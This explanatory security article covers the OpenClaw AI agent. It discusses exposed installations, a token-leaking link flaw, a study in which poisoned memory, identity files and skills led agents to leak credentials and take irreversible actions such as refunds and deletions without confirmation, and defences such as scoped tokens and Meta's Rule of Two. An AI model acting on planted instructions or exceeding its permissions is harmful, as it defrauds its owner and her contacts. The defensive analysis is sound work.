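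OpenClaw 2.0, released at the end of August 2026, masks requests for credentials so that secrets stay out of the chat history and the model's context, as TechSpot reported. It can also connect to the password manager 1Password. This makes it harder for planted text to get a secret out of the model. But a program can still read secrets stored on the disk without going through the model, and the sandbox, which would limit what the agent's commands can access, is still off by default. Setup starts by scanning the computer for the owner's existing AI accounts, according to Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*. The scan is convenient, but it also shows how easily any program on the same computer can find those accounts.

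### Adding up the invented agent

An attacker with full use of the invented agent could do the following:

| What the attacker reaches | What the attacker could do | What the owner could repair |
|---|---|---|
| Payment card | Spend up to 3,000 euros a month | Some or all of it, if the merchant or bank agrees |
| Mailbox | Copy all stored mail, send mail in her name, delete messages | Recently deleted messages, but neither copies nor sent mail |
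| Contacts | Write to everyone she knows from her real address | She can warn them, but a friend may already have paid |
| Cloud drive | Copy, alter or delete files | Altered and deleted files, if the service keeps old versions |
| Accounts recoverable by email | Set a new password and use whatever the account holds | The account, if the provider accepts her proof of identity |

The agent's card has a limit of 3,000 euros per calendar month, so an attacker who starts on the 30th could spend 6,000 euros in a few days. Over three months without discovery, the loss could reach 9,000 euros. The limit doesn't cover other cards saved in online shops. If a shop resets passwords by email, an attacker with access to the email account could take over the shop account and use the card on file there.

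Suppose 60 of the owner's accounts send password reset links to this mailbox, and 15 of them also require a second step that the attacker can't complete. The attacker could take over the other 45. Together with the three accounts she connected to the agent, a compromise could reach 48 accounts.

A compromised agent can harm people who never chose to use one. It can send the user's contacts a request from her real address, and mail services' checks for forged senders will pass the message because it does come from her account. The table describes an attack better than an error, since an agent that has merely made a mistake is unlikely to reset passwords or defraud her friends. But a single mistaken command could still empty her cloud drive.

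### Exposed, vulnerable and compromised installations

Early in 2026, several companies searched the internet for exposed OpenClaw installations, meaning ones that answer connections from the public internet. Most of the published numbers are counts of exposed installations. Fewer are estimates of how many installations are vulnerable, meaning that a flaw or setting would let an outsider take control, and almost none are counts of compromised installations, where an outsider has already taken control.

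Censys, which scans the internet and indexes the systems that respond, searched for control panels by web page title. Its *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports that the count rose from about 1,000 to more than 21,000 in under a week. SecurityScorecard searched for the control panel's browser-tab icon. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* gives the figures from an early edition of SecurityScorecard's report. Mynavi News' *数千のOpenClawインスタンスがアクセス可能、設定の確認を* (2026) gives a much lower count from Shodan, another search engine for connected devices. A self-published article on longform.social and *ASTELD* (2026), which proposes a system for classifying agents, cover the end of March.

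| Date in 2026 | Exposed installations | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | 21,639 | Censys |
| February | 40,214, at 28,663 internet addresses | SecurityScorecard, early edition |
| February | 42,900 internet addresses | SecurityScorecard, later edition |
| 12 February (date of report) | 4,765 | Shodan, in Mynavi News |
| 31 March | 63,070 | Censys, as cited by longform.social |
| Late March | about 500,000 | Live checks cited by *ASTELD* |

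The last two figures describe the same week and differ by a factor of eight. Some scanners count addresses, others count every service that responds, and a single machine can appear more than once. SecurityScorecard's page shows how much this matters. Its icon search returned more than 40,000 matches, but only 4,574 addresses remained after it removed duplicates. A safe conclusion is that tens of thousands of people had put an agent's control panel on the open internet. (Even "people" is a guess, since one person can run many installations.)

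The companies also disagree about why these installations are exposed. SecurityScorecard blames OpenClaw's default setting, which it says accepts connections from anywhere. Censys says the default accepts only local connections. *ASTELD* agrees, and attributes the exposure to badly configured containers (packaged copies of a program that run in isolation), cloud hosting, and owners who chose to expose their installations. If the default is local only, these counts probably don't include owners who install OpenClaw on a laptop and leave the settings alone.

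Censys found that most of the installations it could see still required a token, so exposure alone doesn't let a stranger in. SecurityScorecard flagged 15,200 installations as apparently open to complete takeover. That was 35.4% of the addresses in the later edition of its report, while press coverage of the early edition gave 63%. SecurityScorecard based its assessment partly on the product's name. Of the control panels whose titles it read, 78% still carried one of the product's two earlier names, from which it inferred that most ran versions older than the latest security fixes.

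SecurityScorecard explains that an installation can be linked to "prior breach activity" because the organisation hosting it appears in records of earlier breaches. A large cloud provider will appear in such records whatever happens to any one customer's agent, so the figures are not counts of hijacked agents. Infosecurity Magazine nevertheless presented the early figure of 549 as a sign that attackers were already at work. The later edition raised the figure to 53,300, which is more than the number of exposed addresses it found.

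Direct evidence of intrusion comes from individual cases. Mynavi News reports that the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly obtained an Anthropic key, a Telegram token, Slack credentials and stored conversations through one unprotected control panel. He traced the problem to a rule that trusted any connection from the same machine. Many owners place the agent behind a proxy, a program that receives outside traffic and passes it along, so strangers' connections appeared to come from that machine. *Scanning for AI Models* (Bruneau, 2026) recorded internet probes that named OpenClaw from 10 March onwards, apparently all from one address. These probes show that somebody was looking for such agents, but they do not show whether anyone got into one.

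### A link that handed over control

One serious flaw affected owners who had kept their agents off the public internet. OpenClaw's control panel is a web page that logs in to the gateway with a stored token. Before version 2026.1.29, the page accepted the gateway's address from any link that opened it and connected at once. A malicious link could contain the address of an attacker's computer, and the page would send the token there. The attacker could then use the token to log in to the real gateway.

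The flaw is listed as CVE-2026-25253. According to the maintainers' advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-g8p2-7wf7-98mq* (2026), the token gave its holder operator-level access, which was enough to change the sandbox and tool rules and run code on the machine. The advisory rates the severity at 8.8 out of 10. The attack worked even if the gateway accepted connections only from its own computer, because the attacker could reach it through the owner's browser on that computer. The owner had to have logged in to the control panel, and then had to click the link or visit a malicious page.

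Researchers at the security company DepthFirst found the flaw in late January 2026, according to the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* (2026). The corrected version came out on 29 January according to SecurityScorecard, or 30 January according to The Hacker News (2026), and OSV's record of the advisory is dated 2 February. The control panel now asks the owner to confirm a new gateway address before connecting. The update doesn't cancel stolen credentials, so the university also told users to replace theirs if they had visited untrusted sites while running an old version.

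The university knew of no confirmed widespread exploitation on 4 February, and in May a copy of OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) still did not mark the flaw as known to be exploited. Together these make a large campaign unlikely. They are weaker evidence about isolated cases, because private owners may never find out that someone stole their token, and those who do have little reason to report it to a vulnerability database.

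The flaw was one of many. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counts 470 security advisories between 31 January and 15 April 2026, in three waves of 73, 150 and 247. The rise doesn't show that the software was getting worse, because by the third wave more researchers were looking and the project had a better process for handling reports. The study singles out the gateway because it sits between all the other components, so whoever controls it gets access to each of them. In July, GitLab's *GHSA-grc3-2j34-p6gm* (2026) described another flaw that could send out the gateway's credentials, this time to a model-supplied address on the same machine.

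Most reported OpenClaw failures are ordinary software faults. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) sorted the reports by type of weakness. Access problems, such as weak logins and overly broad permissions, made up 35.3%, followed by exposure at 18.4% and injection at 16.7%. One user, who had connected the agent to Discord and Telegram, complained that it began sending messages on Discord and Instagram without his permission. These percentages are shares of reports and don't measure how much damage each failure did. They also apply poorly to vendor-hosted agents, whose owners have no gateway of their own to misconfigure.

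### What a poisoned agent did with real accounts

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent, Their Asset*, tested how much of an agent's power an attacker could use after changing its persistent state. They ran OpenClaw on a Mac Mini with a working Gmail account, the payment service Stripe, and local files. All the email addresses belonged to the researchers, and Stripe ran in test mode, so no money moved. (They put OpenClaw's size at more than 220,000 deployed instances, but the title of the article they cite describes these as exposed to the internet.)

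In six of their 12 scenarios, the agent leaked login credentials, customer records, the owner's location, a passport scan, confidential work emails or psychiatric notes. In the other six, it did something hard to reverse. It cancelled every customer's subscription, refunded all recent charges, ended a business contract by email, emailed instructions to give the attacker control of a cloud account, permanently deleted recent mail, or erased its own workspace.

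In each attack, the researchers first changed the agent's state and then sent an innocent-sounding request through Telegram. They sent the request in a separate session for every method except one that relied on the current conversation. They poisoned three kinds of state: "knowledge" (long-term memory and facts planted in the conversation), "identity" (the files that describe the owner and the agent's rules), and "capability" (installed skills). In one knowledge attack, a false note in memory described batch refunds as routine for the business. When asked for the usual refunds, the agent issued them without the confirmation it had asked for when the note was absent.

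Each model went through 88 cases, 12 with a clean state and 76 with a poisoned one, and the researchers ran the whole set five times. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the harmful action went ahead:

| Model | Clean state | Poisoned identity | Poisoned capability | Poisoned knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.0% | 33.1% | 55.4% | 44.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 25.0% | 63.1% | 57.7% | 80.8% |
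| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.7% | 75.4% | 71.5% | 83.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.7% | 85.4% | 88.5% | 89.2% |
| Average | 24.6% | 64.3% | 68.3% | 74.4% |

In about a quarter of the clean-state runs, the agent carried out a damaging request without asking, although nobody had tampered with its state. With only 60 clean runs per model, the differences between models in the clean-state column are imprecise, but the increase after poisoning is far too large to be noise.

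An attack counted as successful only if the agent went ahead without confirmation. If it refused, asked whether the owner was sure, or asked for a missing detail, the researchers recorded a successful defence. The table's percentages therefore understate the risk to an owner who approves questions without reading them. In a scheduled run, a question may stop the job, which is safe, but the question gives no protection if the agent has standing permission to continue. The researchers sent their requests as chat messages, so they didn't measure how often scheduled runs would cause the same harm.

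The capability column combines results from two kinds of poisoned skill. Some contained a harmful instruction in their written text, and others hid the harmful action in a script. The written instruction worked on Sonnet 4.5 in 75% of runs but on Opus 4.6 in only 3.3%. The script worked on both in every run, because neither model checked its contents before running it. GPT-5.4 sometimes read the script and refused, but still ran it 77.1% of the time. All four models have since had successors, which may well resist planted text better, but that would not help against a script the model never reads.

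### Three defences and the cost of locking memory

Wang, Tu and colleagues tried three defences on Sonnet 4.5, the model with the highest average success rate under attack. They added safety facts to its memory, such as that refunds are irreversible, and rules to its instruction file, including one to confirm before acting on outside systems. They also installed GuardianClaw, a security skill with a checklist for the agent to go through before any action with serious consequences.

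| Defence | Clean state | Poisoned identity | Poisoned capability | Poisoned knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 85.4% | 88.5% | 89.2% |
| Safety facts in memory | 8.3% | 36.2% | 76.9% | 35.8% |
| Rules in the instruction file | 13.3% | 49.2% | 75.4% | 55.0% |
| Checklist skill, loaded at the start | 1.7% | 9.2% | 63.8% | 17.5% |

The checklist worked best, but only because the researchers loaded it at the start of each session. When they only installed it, the agent didn't open it and poisoned knowledge still succeeded in 71.7% of runs, so installing a security skill does little to protect an owner if nothing loads it. Even with the checklist loaded, poisoned skills succeeded in nearly two-thirds of runs, because a hidden script runs without going through the model.

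A further defensive instruction told the agent to show its owner any lasting change to its memory or identity files and wait for approval before writing it. Across the four models, the share of malicious changes that got through fell from 87.0% to 5.0%, but the share of legitimate updates that got through, such as changes to a contact's details, also fell, from 100% to about 6%. Sonnet 4.5 let through a larger share of malicious changes (16.8%) than of legitimate ones (13.2%).

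The researchers describe this as a trade-off between safety and an agent's ability to learn. The models clearly failed to tell good updates from bad ones, but "blocked" may overstate how much learning was lost. The instruction asked the agent to propose a change and wait, so an owner who answered could presumably have saved many of the legitimate updates, though the requests would interrupt her. The problem is worse for an agent that works at night, because its proposals pile up until the owner reads them, and by then she may be inclined to approve them all.

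### Does the study assume too much?

One objection is that the researchers skipped most of the steps an outside attacker would need to get in. They wrote prompts that led the agent to change its own files, and they installed the malicious skills themselves. An outside attacker first has to get an email or a web page in front of the agent, and the agent then has to treat it as worth keeping.

The objection is right that the 74.4% is the chance of harm once the attacker's text has reached the agent in the form tested in the study. If only one attempt in a hundred gets that far, the chance of harm per attempt is about 0.7%. Quoting the study's figures as the probability that an OpenClaw agent will harm its owner confuses the likelihood of a compromise with its consequences.

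The missing step is plausible, though. Models accepted most of the false entries that reached them, and for long-term memory the rate ranged from 75% on Opus 4.6 to 100% on Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4. In the heartbeat experiments by Zhang and colleagues, false posts from an ordinary feed reached an agent's memory in up to 29% of runs, although only after the owner had asked it to save what it had learned. The two studies used different models and different kinds of false claim, so their percentages should not be multiplied together, but they show that each part of the route works under some conditions.

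The study covers only one product and 12 hand-designed scenarios. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) reports that 113 of 205 attacks succeeded against QClaw, a related product, including 12 of 14 attempts to access credentials. Those tests used a different list of attacks, so the two studies' totals aren't comparable, but the QClaw results make it less likely that the problem is specific to OpenClaw's code.

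The objection is weakest for skills. An attacker can poison them by persuading the owner to install something useful, whereas poisoning a memory file requires getting text past the model. The agent the owner set up for mail and payments already has six skills from strangers.

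## Limiting what the agent's credentials allow

Limiting a credential's permissions can prevent damage that a better model can't. A script hidden in a skill, for example, can do damage without the model ever reading it. But if the agent's mail token doesn't permit deletion, the mail service will reject any request to delete mail, whether it comes from a hidden script, a planted email or a mistake.

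Limits on an agent's credentials apply the principle of least privilege, one of eight design principles for protection mechanisms that Saltzer and Schroeder set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). It holds that every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job." The main benefit is that an accident or error does less damage. There are also fewer programs to audit when somebody suspects misuse. Levchenko (2017), in *Principles*, reproduces the original page for a course on computer security.

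For an agent, least privilege means limiting which account a credential opens, which operations it permits, whom the agent can write to or how much it can spend, and how long the credential works. The invented agent is poorly limited in all four ways. It can read, send and delete messages in its owner's mailbox, write to anyone, and spend 3,000 euros a month, and it keeps its access until she remembers to withdraw it.

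Saltzer and Schroeder also recommended listing what is allowed instead of what is forbidden. This choice matters more when the program runs at night. If the owner forgets to list a permitted action, the job fails and she finds out the next morning, but normal use won't reveal a missing prohibition, which leaves the agent with access it shouldn't have.

### Accounts that belong to the agent

Microsoft and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), in its *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), both recommend creating accounts and tokens only for the agent. An agent with its own mailbox doesn't receive password-reset links for its owner's other accounts, because those go to the owner's own address. If someone hijacks the agent and uses its mailbox to write to the owner's friends, the mail comes from an address they don't know. The owner can also close the agent's account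 without losing their own.

Most people, though, want an agent to deal with the mail they already receive. The owner can forward that mail to the agent's address, but forwarding everything would include the reset links. A filter that forwards only mail from known customers and suppliers would exclude those links and most mail from strangers. If only 4 of the 20 hostile emails a month got past the filter, the chance that at least one succeeds would fall from 18% to about 4%, assuming the same 1% chance of success per email as before. Hostile mail sent from a supplier's hijacked account would still get through.

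The technology news site VentureBeat suggests running OpenClaw on throwaway identities for the first 30 days, with a new email account that has no contacts and a calendar of made-up appointments. If the agent misbehaves, nothing of value is exposed. But a new email account receives little hostile mail, so a month without incidents is weak evidence that the agent is safe unless the owner also sends it test attacks, as VentureBeat recommends.

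IMDA also proposes dividing access by task, such as using one agent for scheduling and another for coding, instead of one "all-powerful" agent. Pirch and colleagues want similar limits for each skill. They point out that a weather skill doesn't need to read private email. IronClaw, the security-focused agent they tested, has four coarse permissions for its sandboxed tools, but finer control is still uncommon. An owner who wants to give one skill less access than the rest will often have to put it in a separate agent.

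### What a Gmail token can separate

How narrow a token can be depends on the service that issues it. Google publishes the list of scopes for Gmail, and the ones that matter most for an agent permit the following:

| Scope | Reading | Sending | Deleting |
|---|---|---|---|
| gmail.metadata | Headers and labels, but not the text | No | No |
| gmail.readonly | All messages and settings | No | No |
| gmail.send | No | Yes | No |
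| gmail.compose | Drafts | Yes | Drafts |
| gmail.modify | All messages | Yes | To the bin, but not permanently |
| Full access | All messages | Yes | Permanently, bypassing the bin |

If the example agent doesn't need to delete mail, its owner can grant it only gmail.readonly and gmail.send, so an attacker can't use it to delete her messages. If it has to tidy the inbox, she can grant gmail.modify, which keeps deleted messages in the bin for a while. Google advises developers to request full access only for programs that need to delete mail immediately and permanently, which very few personal assistants need to do.

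Some useful combinations of Gmail permissions aren't available. The scope for managing drafts, gmail.compose, also permits sending, so it can't limit an agent to writing drafts for its owner to send. An agent that only files and archives messages needs gmail.modify, which also permits sending. In both cases the owner has to rely on the agent's runtime, or on another program between the agent and Gmail, to block sending. A hidden script that obtains the token can bypass a block in the runtime.

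None of the scopes limits who can receive a message, and a token that can read one message can read them all. The read-only scope therefore exposes old tax correspondence and new reset links alike. The metadata scope hides the text of messages, but an agent that sees only senders and subject lines can't summarise much. (Some services put login codes in the subject line, so even this isn't airtight.)

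Google also offers narrower scopes for Gmail add-ons, and it classes two of them as non-sensitive. One lets an add-on view messages, and the other lets it manage drafts and send mail. Both work only when the user interacts with the add-on, so a scheduled agent running unattended can't use them.

Other services have their own lists of permissions, and some offer less choice. IMDA notes that an agent's access within an application can be limited only if the application has controls for this. An owner comparing two calendar services might reasonably prefer the one that lets her share only one calendar with the agent.

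### Expiry dates and hidden secrets

Microsoft and IMDA both favour short-lived tokens, which limit how long a thief can use a stolen copy. If a job runs once each morning with a token that expires after ten minutes, the token works for about 0.7% of the day.

The invented agent would benefit less from short-lived access tokens. It runs every 30 minutes, so if its tokens last an hour, there is always a valid one. Its software must also renew them unattended using a refresh token, and a thief who copies the refresh token can renew them too. Nor does a short lifetime protect against planted text, because the agent reads and acts on it during a run, when it needs a valid token.

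IMDA recommends replacing credentials regularly, and immediately if the agent behaves oddly, someone discloses a vulnerability, or an installed skill turns out to be malicious. Replacing credentials cuts off a thief's access even if nobody has noticed the theft, but it can't recover what the thief has already copied.

A secret broker keeps credentials away from the agent. The agent sends its request with a placeholder where the password or token would normally go. A separate program, which the agent can't change, intercepts the request, fetches the real credential from a protected store, inserts it and passes the request on. *So, you want to run OpenClaw?*, published by the software consultancy Thoughtworks, gives Gondolin as an example. Gondolin runs the agent in a small virtual machine that contains placeholders instead of the real keys, which Gondolin inserts as requests leave the machine.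 Pirch and colleagues report that NemoClaw, another of the agents they tested, also keeps credentials where the agent can't read them directly.

With a broker, planted text can't make the model reveal the real key, because the model never receives it, and password-stealing malware on the agent's machine finds only placeholders. The broker has to tie each placeholder to one service. Otherwise an attacker could get the agent to send the placeholder to the attacker's server, and the broker would fill in the real key.

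But the agent can still use the credential. If a planted email leads it to ask the mail service to send the tax return to a stranger, the broker inserts the token and the service sends the message. Brokers protect secrets from theft but do much less about the confused deputy problem. They can help with it if they also check what each request does and refuse some actions, such as deletions, but then the owner has to write those rules.

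*Inside the lethal trifecta*, by the security company Sophos, describes a related tool called nono, which keeps credentials out of the agent's memory and has the operating system's kernel block access to sensitive files. The model can't override these limits. But nono is for developers working at their own computers, not for agents that run remotely for long periods, so a protection that suits a supervised coding assistant may not be available for a scheduled agent.

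### Caps on spending and lists of destinations

A spending cap enforced by the card issuer works even if everything else fails. If a card has a 200-euro limit, the issuer will decline any payment that would take spending over it, whoever makes the payment. An instruction to "never spend more than 200 euros" is weaker because the model may not follow it.

A spending cap doesn't stop fraudulent payments below the limit, so an attacker who spends 20 euros at a time may go unnoticed for months. It also blocks legitimate purchases above the limit. If an agent is due to renew a 240-euro annual subscription, its owner will have to pay for it herself or raise the limit for a day.

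A list of permitted destinations limits where the agent can send data, much as a spending cap limits what it can spend. Microsoft advises owners to restrict the agent's outgoing connections to the ones it needs. IMDA prefers a proxy (a program that all outgoing traffic passes through) to a simple firewall list, because a proxy can also inspect requests, limit how often the agent makes them, and record them. If the list contains only the mail service, the model provider and one online shop, the agent cannot follow a planted instruction to upload files to an unknown site.

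Stolen data can also leave through permitted services, and Thoughtworks warns that any domain on the list could be used this way. The invented agent's list has to include the mail service, which lets the agent write to anyone. Pirch and colleagues therefore recommend a second filter that restricts which accounts a skill may contact within a service. Of the four agents they tested, only NemoClaw filtered outgoing traffic across all these routes.

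No Gmail scope limits who the agent can email, so the owner would need a relay that holds the sending credential and forwards only messages to addresses on her list. The relay has to run outside the agent's control. IMDA makes the same point about emergency stops and logs, saying that an agent "is not contained" if it can switch off its own controls.

### A separate machine

Microsoft advises running OpenClaw only on a dedicated virtual machine (a simulated computer that runs inside a real one) or on a physical device that nobody uses for daily work, and treating either as disposable. Like the spare computer described earlier, this setup protects the owner's files but not her online accounts.

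The quality of the isolation varies. If the owner turns it on, OpenClaw's sandbox runs the agent's tools in containers, but the documentation quoted by Sophos warns that "This is not a perfect security boundary." IMDA says basic containers or virtual machines may not be enough by themselves, because containers share the host's kernel and programs sometimes escape from them. That reason applies less to virtual machines, which have their own kernels, but IMDA's advice to combine isolation with dedicated identities and limits on outgoing traffic makes sense for both.

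Some setups discard the machine the agent runs on. VentureBeat describes Moltworker, software from the internet company Cloudflare that runs OpenClaw in a temporary virtual machine for about 7 to 10 dollars a month. Discarding the machine leaves nothing for an attacker to use, as VentureBeat claims, only if the owner also gives up persistent storage, where Moltworker can keep conversation history and paired devices. A poisoned note in that storage would carry over to the new machine.

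Microsoft recommends rebuilding the agent regularly, and immediately if it behaves strangely. According to Microsoft, a copy of OpenClaw's workspace folder captures the agent's state without its credentials, while a copy of the whole OpenClaw directory includes the tokens. A copy without tokens is safer to store, but either could contain a false memory planted before the copy was made. The owner needs a backup from before the attack, and may not know when the attack happened. IMDA adds that recovery may also involve outside services, where a forwarding rule or changed file would survive a rebuild.

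Restrictions can also fail without anyone noticing. IMDA warns that a network rule may have no effect because of another system setting, and recommends testing restrictions by asking the agent to do things it shouldn't be able to do. An owner who has blocked deletion could ask the agent to delete a test message and check that the message is still there.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

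The limits so far apply to single credentials, but some permissions are much more dangerous in combination. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes three capabilities that together make data theft easy: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. An attacker can plant an instruction in the untrusted content that tells the agent to collect the private data and send it out.

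Permission to read and send email provides all three by itself. Willison gives the example of a message asking the assistant to forward its owner's password-reset emails to the attacker and then delete them. He doubts that filters can solve the problem. Vendors advertise that their products catch 95% of attacks, which he calls a failing grade in web security, because attackers can keep trying until one succeeds. He advises people who assemble their own agents to avoid the combination entirely.

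Meta offers a related rule. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) uses these properties:

- [A] The agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It can change state or communicate externally.

Meta says an agent should have at most two of the three properties within a session until there is a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection. If a task needs all three, the agent has to be supervised by a person or through some other reliable check.

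Meta applies the rule to Email-Bot, a hypothetical mail assistant that could leak its owner's inbox. One version reads only mail from trusted senders, but can use private data and reply freely [BC]. Another reads any mail and sends freely, but runs in a test environment with no private data [AC]. The third reads both strangers' mail and the private inbox, but can send only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft [AB]. The test environment is of little use to someone who wants help with a real inbox. The other two versions correspond to the sender filter and the recipient list described above.

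The two approaches lead to different designs when an agent can do damage without sending anything out. Suppose an agent reads incoming invoices and files them on the cloud drive, where it can also delete old files, but it can't send messages or open web pages. The lethal trifecta is incomplete because stolen data has no way out, and Willison's rule covers only data theft. Under Meta's rule, however, the agent has all three properties, since deleting a file changes state. A planted email could make the agent empty the drive, so the owner should remove its ability to delete and overwrite files or check those actions herself.

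A design can satisfy both rules and still cost the owner a lot of money. The summarising agent from earlier reads strangers' mail and private data but can't act. It could still report false bank details for a supplier, which the owner might then use. Meta says the rule doesn't cover "lower consequence" results such as misinformation in an answer, but paying 5,000 euros into the wrong account is a serious consequence. Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes Meta's diagram as labelling every pair of properties "Safe", though Meta warns in its own text that designs that follow the rule can still fail.

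Outgoing channels can also be easy to overlook. Willison counts loading an image or showing the user a link to click as outgoing channels, along with opening web pages. If the summarising agent writes its own links, one could carry a line from a private email to an attacker's site when the owner clicks it. Ordinary software should therefore create the links from each summary item to its original message.

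Persistent memory also makes Meta's rule harder to apply, because the rule counts properties per session. In one session, an agent might read strangers' posts and private files and write a note to its memory. In the next, it might send email without opening any outside material. Neither session seems to have all three properties, but a stranger's claim can pass from the first to the second through the note, much as in the heartbeat experiments. The memory could count as an untrustworthy input, or writing to it could count as a change of state. Meta doesn't specify which, so an owner has to decide before applying the rule to a scheduled agent.

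Meta allows an agent to change properties within a session. For example, it might search the web without access to private data, then permanently lose its outside connection before opening internal systems. Any planted text would still be in the context but couldn't make the agent send anything out. The agent would also have to lose the ability to alter those systems, or the text could make it damage them.

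Meta acknowledges that the rule does not suit background processes well, because asking for human approval there is disruptive or ineffective. Most scheduled agents run as background processes. Meta is researching whether other AI systems could supervise agents, but for now it prefers conventional software limits and human approval. It regards the rule as a supplement to least privilege.

### Separating the reader from the actor

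One way to follow either rule is to split the work between two agents. One reads strangers' emails but has no tools that can act, while the other holds the credentials and never sees the emails. An instruction planted in an email then reaches only the agent that can't carry it out.

The benefit depends on what passes between the two. Suppose the invented agent's owner wants it to pay small invoices:

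1. The reading agent opens an invoice and returns only a supplier number, an amount and a due date.
2. An ordinary program checks that the supplier is on the owner's list, that the amount is below 150 euros and that the date is valid.
3. The acting agent pays the supplier, using bank details that the owner entered herself.

An attacker can't redirect the payment by emailing "we have changed banks", because none of the fields can contain an account number. The attacker might still get the reading agent to report a false amount, such as 149 euros, but the money would go to the real supplier, who can return it.

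Suppose the owner finds this too rigid and adds a field for notes. The reading agent fills it with "The supplier has moved to a new bank, please use the account below." The acting agent now has the attacker's words in its prompt, so splitting the work has achieved very little. It may even have made the message more convincing, because the message now comes from the reading agent, which the acting agent has reason to trust, instead of from a stranger's email.

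Harmful text can also arrive in pieces. IMDA gives an example of two instructions saved to an agent's memory at different times. The first is to gather all relevant data in one place when preparing financial reports, and the second is to export any such collection to an outside backup. An agent that follows both would send out the owner's financial data. Each instruction seems reasonable alone, so a checker that examines them one at a time could approve both.

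The shared context that Pirch and colleagues found in all four agents also lets one tool's output influence the next. They suggest giving each tool or skill only the data it needs, labelling text with its origin, and cleaning or summarising output before passing it on. Labels and narrow contexts sound promising. Summaries are less convincing if a language model writes them, because the model processes the same planted text and may repeat a false claim, reworded.

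Fixed fields don't work for every task, since a reply to a customer has to contain free text. The reading agent could write that reply while ordinary software sets the recipient to the person who wrote in. A hostile sender could then extract only what the reading agent can access, which should be that conversation and perhaps a price list.

### The invented agent with tighter limits

The owner might start by ordering a card with a limit of 200 euros a month, replacing the broad mail token with separate permissions to read and send, and giving the agent access to one shared folder instead of her whole cloud drive. She can make these changes in an afternoon.

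| What an attacker reaches | Before | After | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment card | 3,000 euros a month | 200 euros a month | Small payments, every month until she notices |
| Stored mail | Copy and delete | Copy only | Every message in the mailbox |
| Cloud drive | All files | One folder | Whatever she puts in the folder |
| Accounts recoverable by email | 45 | 45 | All of them, while reset links reach the agent |
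| Contacts | Everyone | Everyone | Messages from her real address |

The most an attacker can spend on the card each month falls from 3,000 to 200 euros. An attacker who starts at the end of a month could still spend 400 euros in a few days, compared with 6,000 before. With an 18% chance of a successful attack each month, the expected monthly loss falls from 546 euros to about 36.

The last two rows haven't changed. If the owner has 400 contacts and one in a hundred responds to a fake request by sending 200 euros, her friends lose 800 euros in total, four times the new limit on her card. Lowering the limit to 100 euros would not reduce their loss. Using a relay that restricts recipients, or giving the agent its own address, would help more.

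A separate mailbox that receives only filtered business mail would also keep the agent out of the 45 recoverable accounts, because it could no longer read their reset links. The mailbox is harder to set up than a new card but protects far more in this case.

### Official advice and OpenClaw's assumptions about trust

In February 2026, Microsoft advised treating OpenClaw as untrusted code that holds lasting credentials. It recommended giving OpenClaw access only to non-sensitive data and accounts without special privileges, and running it on an isolated machine that somebody monitors and is ready to rebuild. Microsoft added that for most environments the right decision may be not to deploy it at all.

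IMDA's case study of May 2026 gives similar advice but is more open to experiments. It says individuals should avoid using the open-source version for financial transactions or sensitive personal data. That rules out the invented agent as its owner first set it up, and probably also with a 200-euro card. IMDA drew on Microsoft's experience and cites its post, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, though IMDA also consulted other companies and Singapore's government technology and cybersecurity agencies. Both documents predate OpenClaw 2.0, which handles secrets better.

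OpenClaw's security guidance assumes one "trusted boundary" for each gateway, containing either a single operator or a team whose members trust each other. An earlier version described only a single-user personal assistant. Both versions warn that OpenClaw isn't designed to protect hostile users from one another when they share an agent or gateway. They recommend separate gateways and credentials for people who don't trust each other, ideally on separate machines or at least under separate operating-system accounts.

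OpenClaw's *Trust model* treats anyone who can change the gateway's settings on its host machine as a trusted operator. Named roles can restrict what each teammate does, but OpenClaw describes them as aids to collaboration, not a means of isolation. A session's identifier determines where a message goes but doesn't prove that the sender has permission to use that session.

These assumptions suit one person with one agent but are easy to break by accident. IMDA warns that an agent in a shared Slack channel may accept instructions from anyone there, so an owner who adds her agent to a channel with 30 members may have given all 30 some use of her credentials. The assumptions also affect the split between a reading agent and an acting agent. If both run on one gateway, limits on their tools can still help against planted text, but someone who takes over the gateway controls both agents. Separate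 gateways would give better protection but require more work from the owner.

### What the limits cost in usefulness

People install these agents because they can do many things, and every limit reduces what they can do. Thoughtworks has restricted OpenClaw on its own managed systems, but its information security officer, Jim Gumbley, argues that while a sandbox is fine for experiments, agents that do valuable work will need real data and real permissions. Some risk will then remain whatever the owner does, so he wants more effort to go into detecting and stopping bad behaviour.

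Gumbley is right that isolation alone can't make a useful mail agent safe. But detection is a poor replacement for limits, because it can't retrieve a tax return that the agent has already sent. Gumbley says the tools for monitoring agents aren't mature, and in February 2026 he advised limiting, for now, how much damage an agent could do.

There is little evidence on how much these limits reduce an agent's usefulness. Microsoft, IMDA, Meta and Thoughtworks discuss the trade-off or recommend restrictions, but none reports how many tasks an agent fails when its owner applies them. The nearest measurement is the memory-locking experiment by Wang, Tu and colleagues, in which a defensive instruction held up nearly all legitimate updates. This shows that a defence can greatly interfere with legitimate use, but the result may not apply to credential limits such as a token without permission to delete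 mail, because the experiment tested a written instruction that the models applied badly.

Some of these restrictions are probably much more inconvenient than others. A separate machine takes time to set up, but the agent can still answer every email. Withdrawing permission to delete has no drawback if the agent never had a reason to delete. A sender filter is more disruptive because it blocks a new customer's first message from reaching the agent, and a list of allowed websites can make research nearly impossible.

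An owner can use her own records to estimate roughly how much a restriction would inconvenience her. Suppose her agent sends 40 emails a month, 36 of them to people she has written to before. A relay that allows only known recipients would hold back the other four, and she would lose a few minutes dealing with them. She can decide whether to accept that delay much more easily than whether to give the agent "broad access", and she can consider limits on payments and deletions in the same way.

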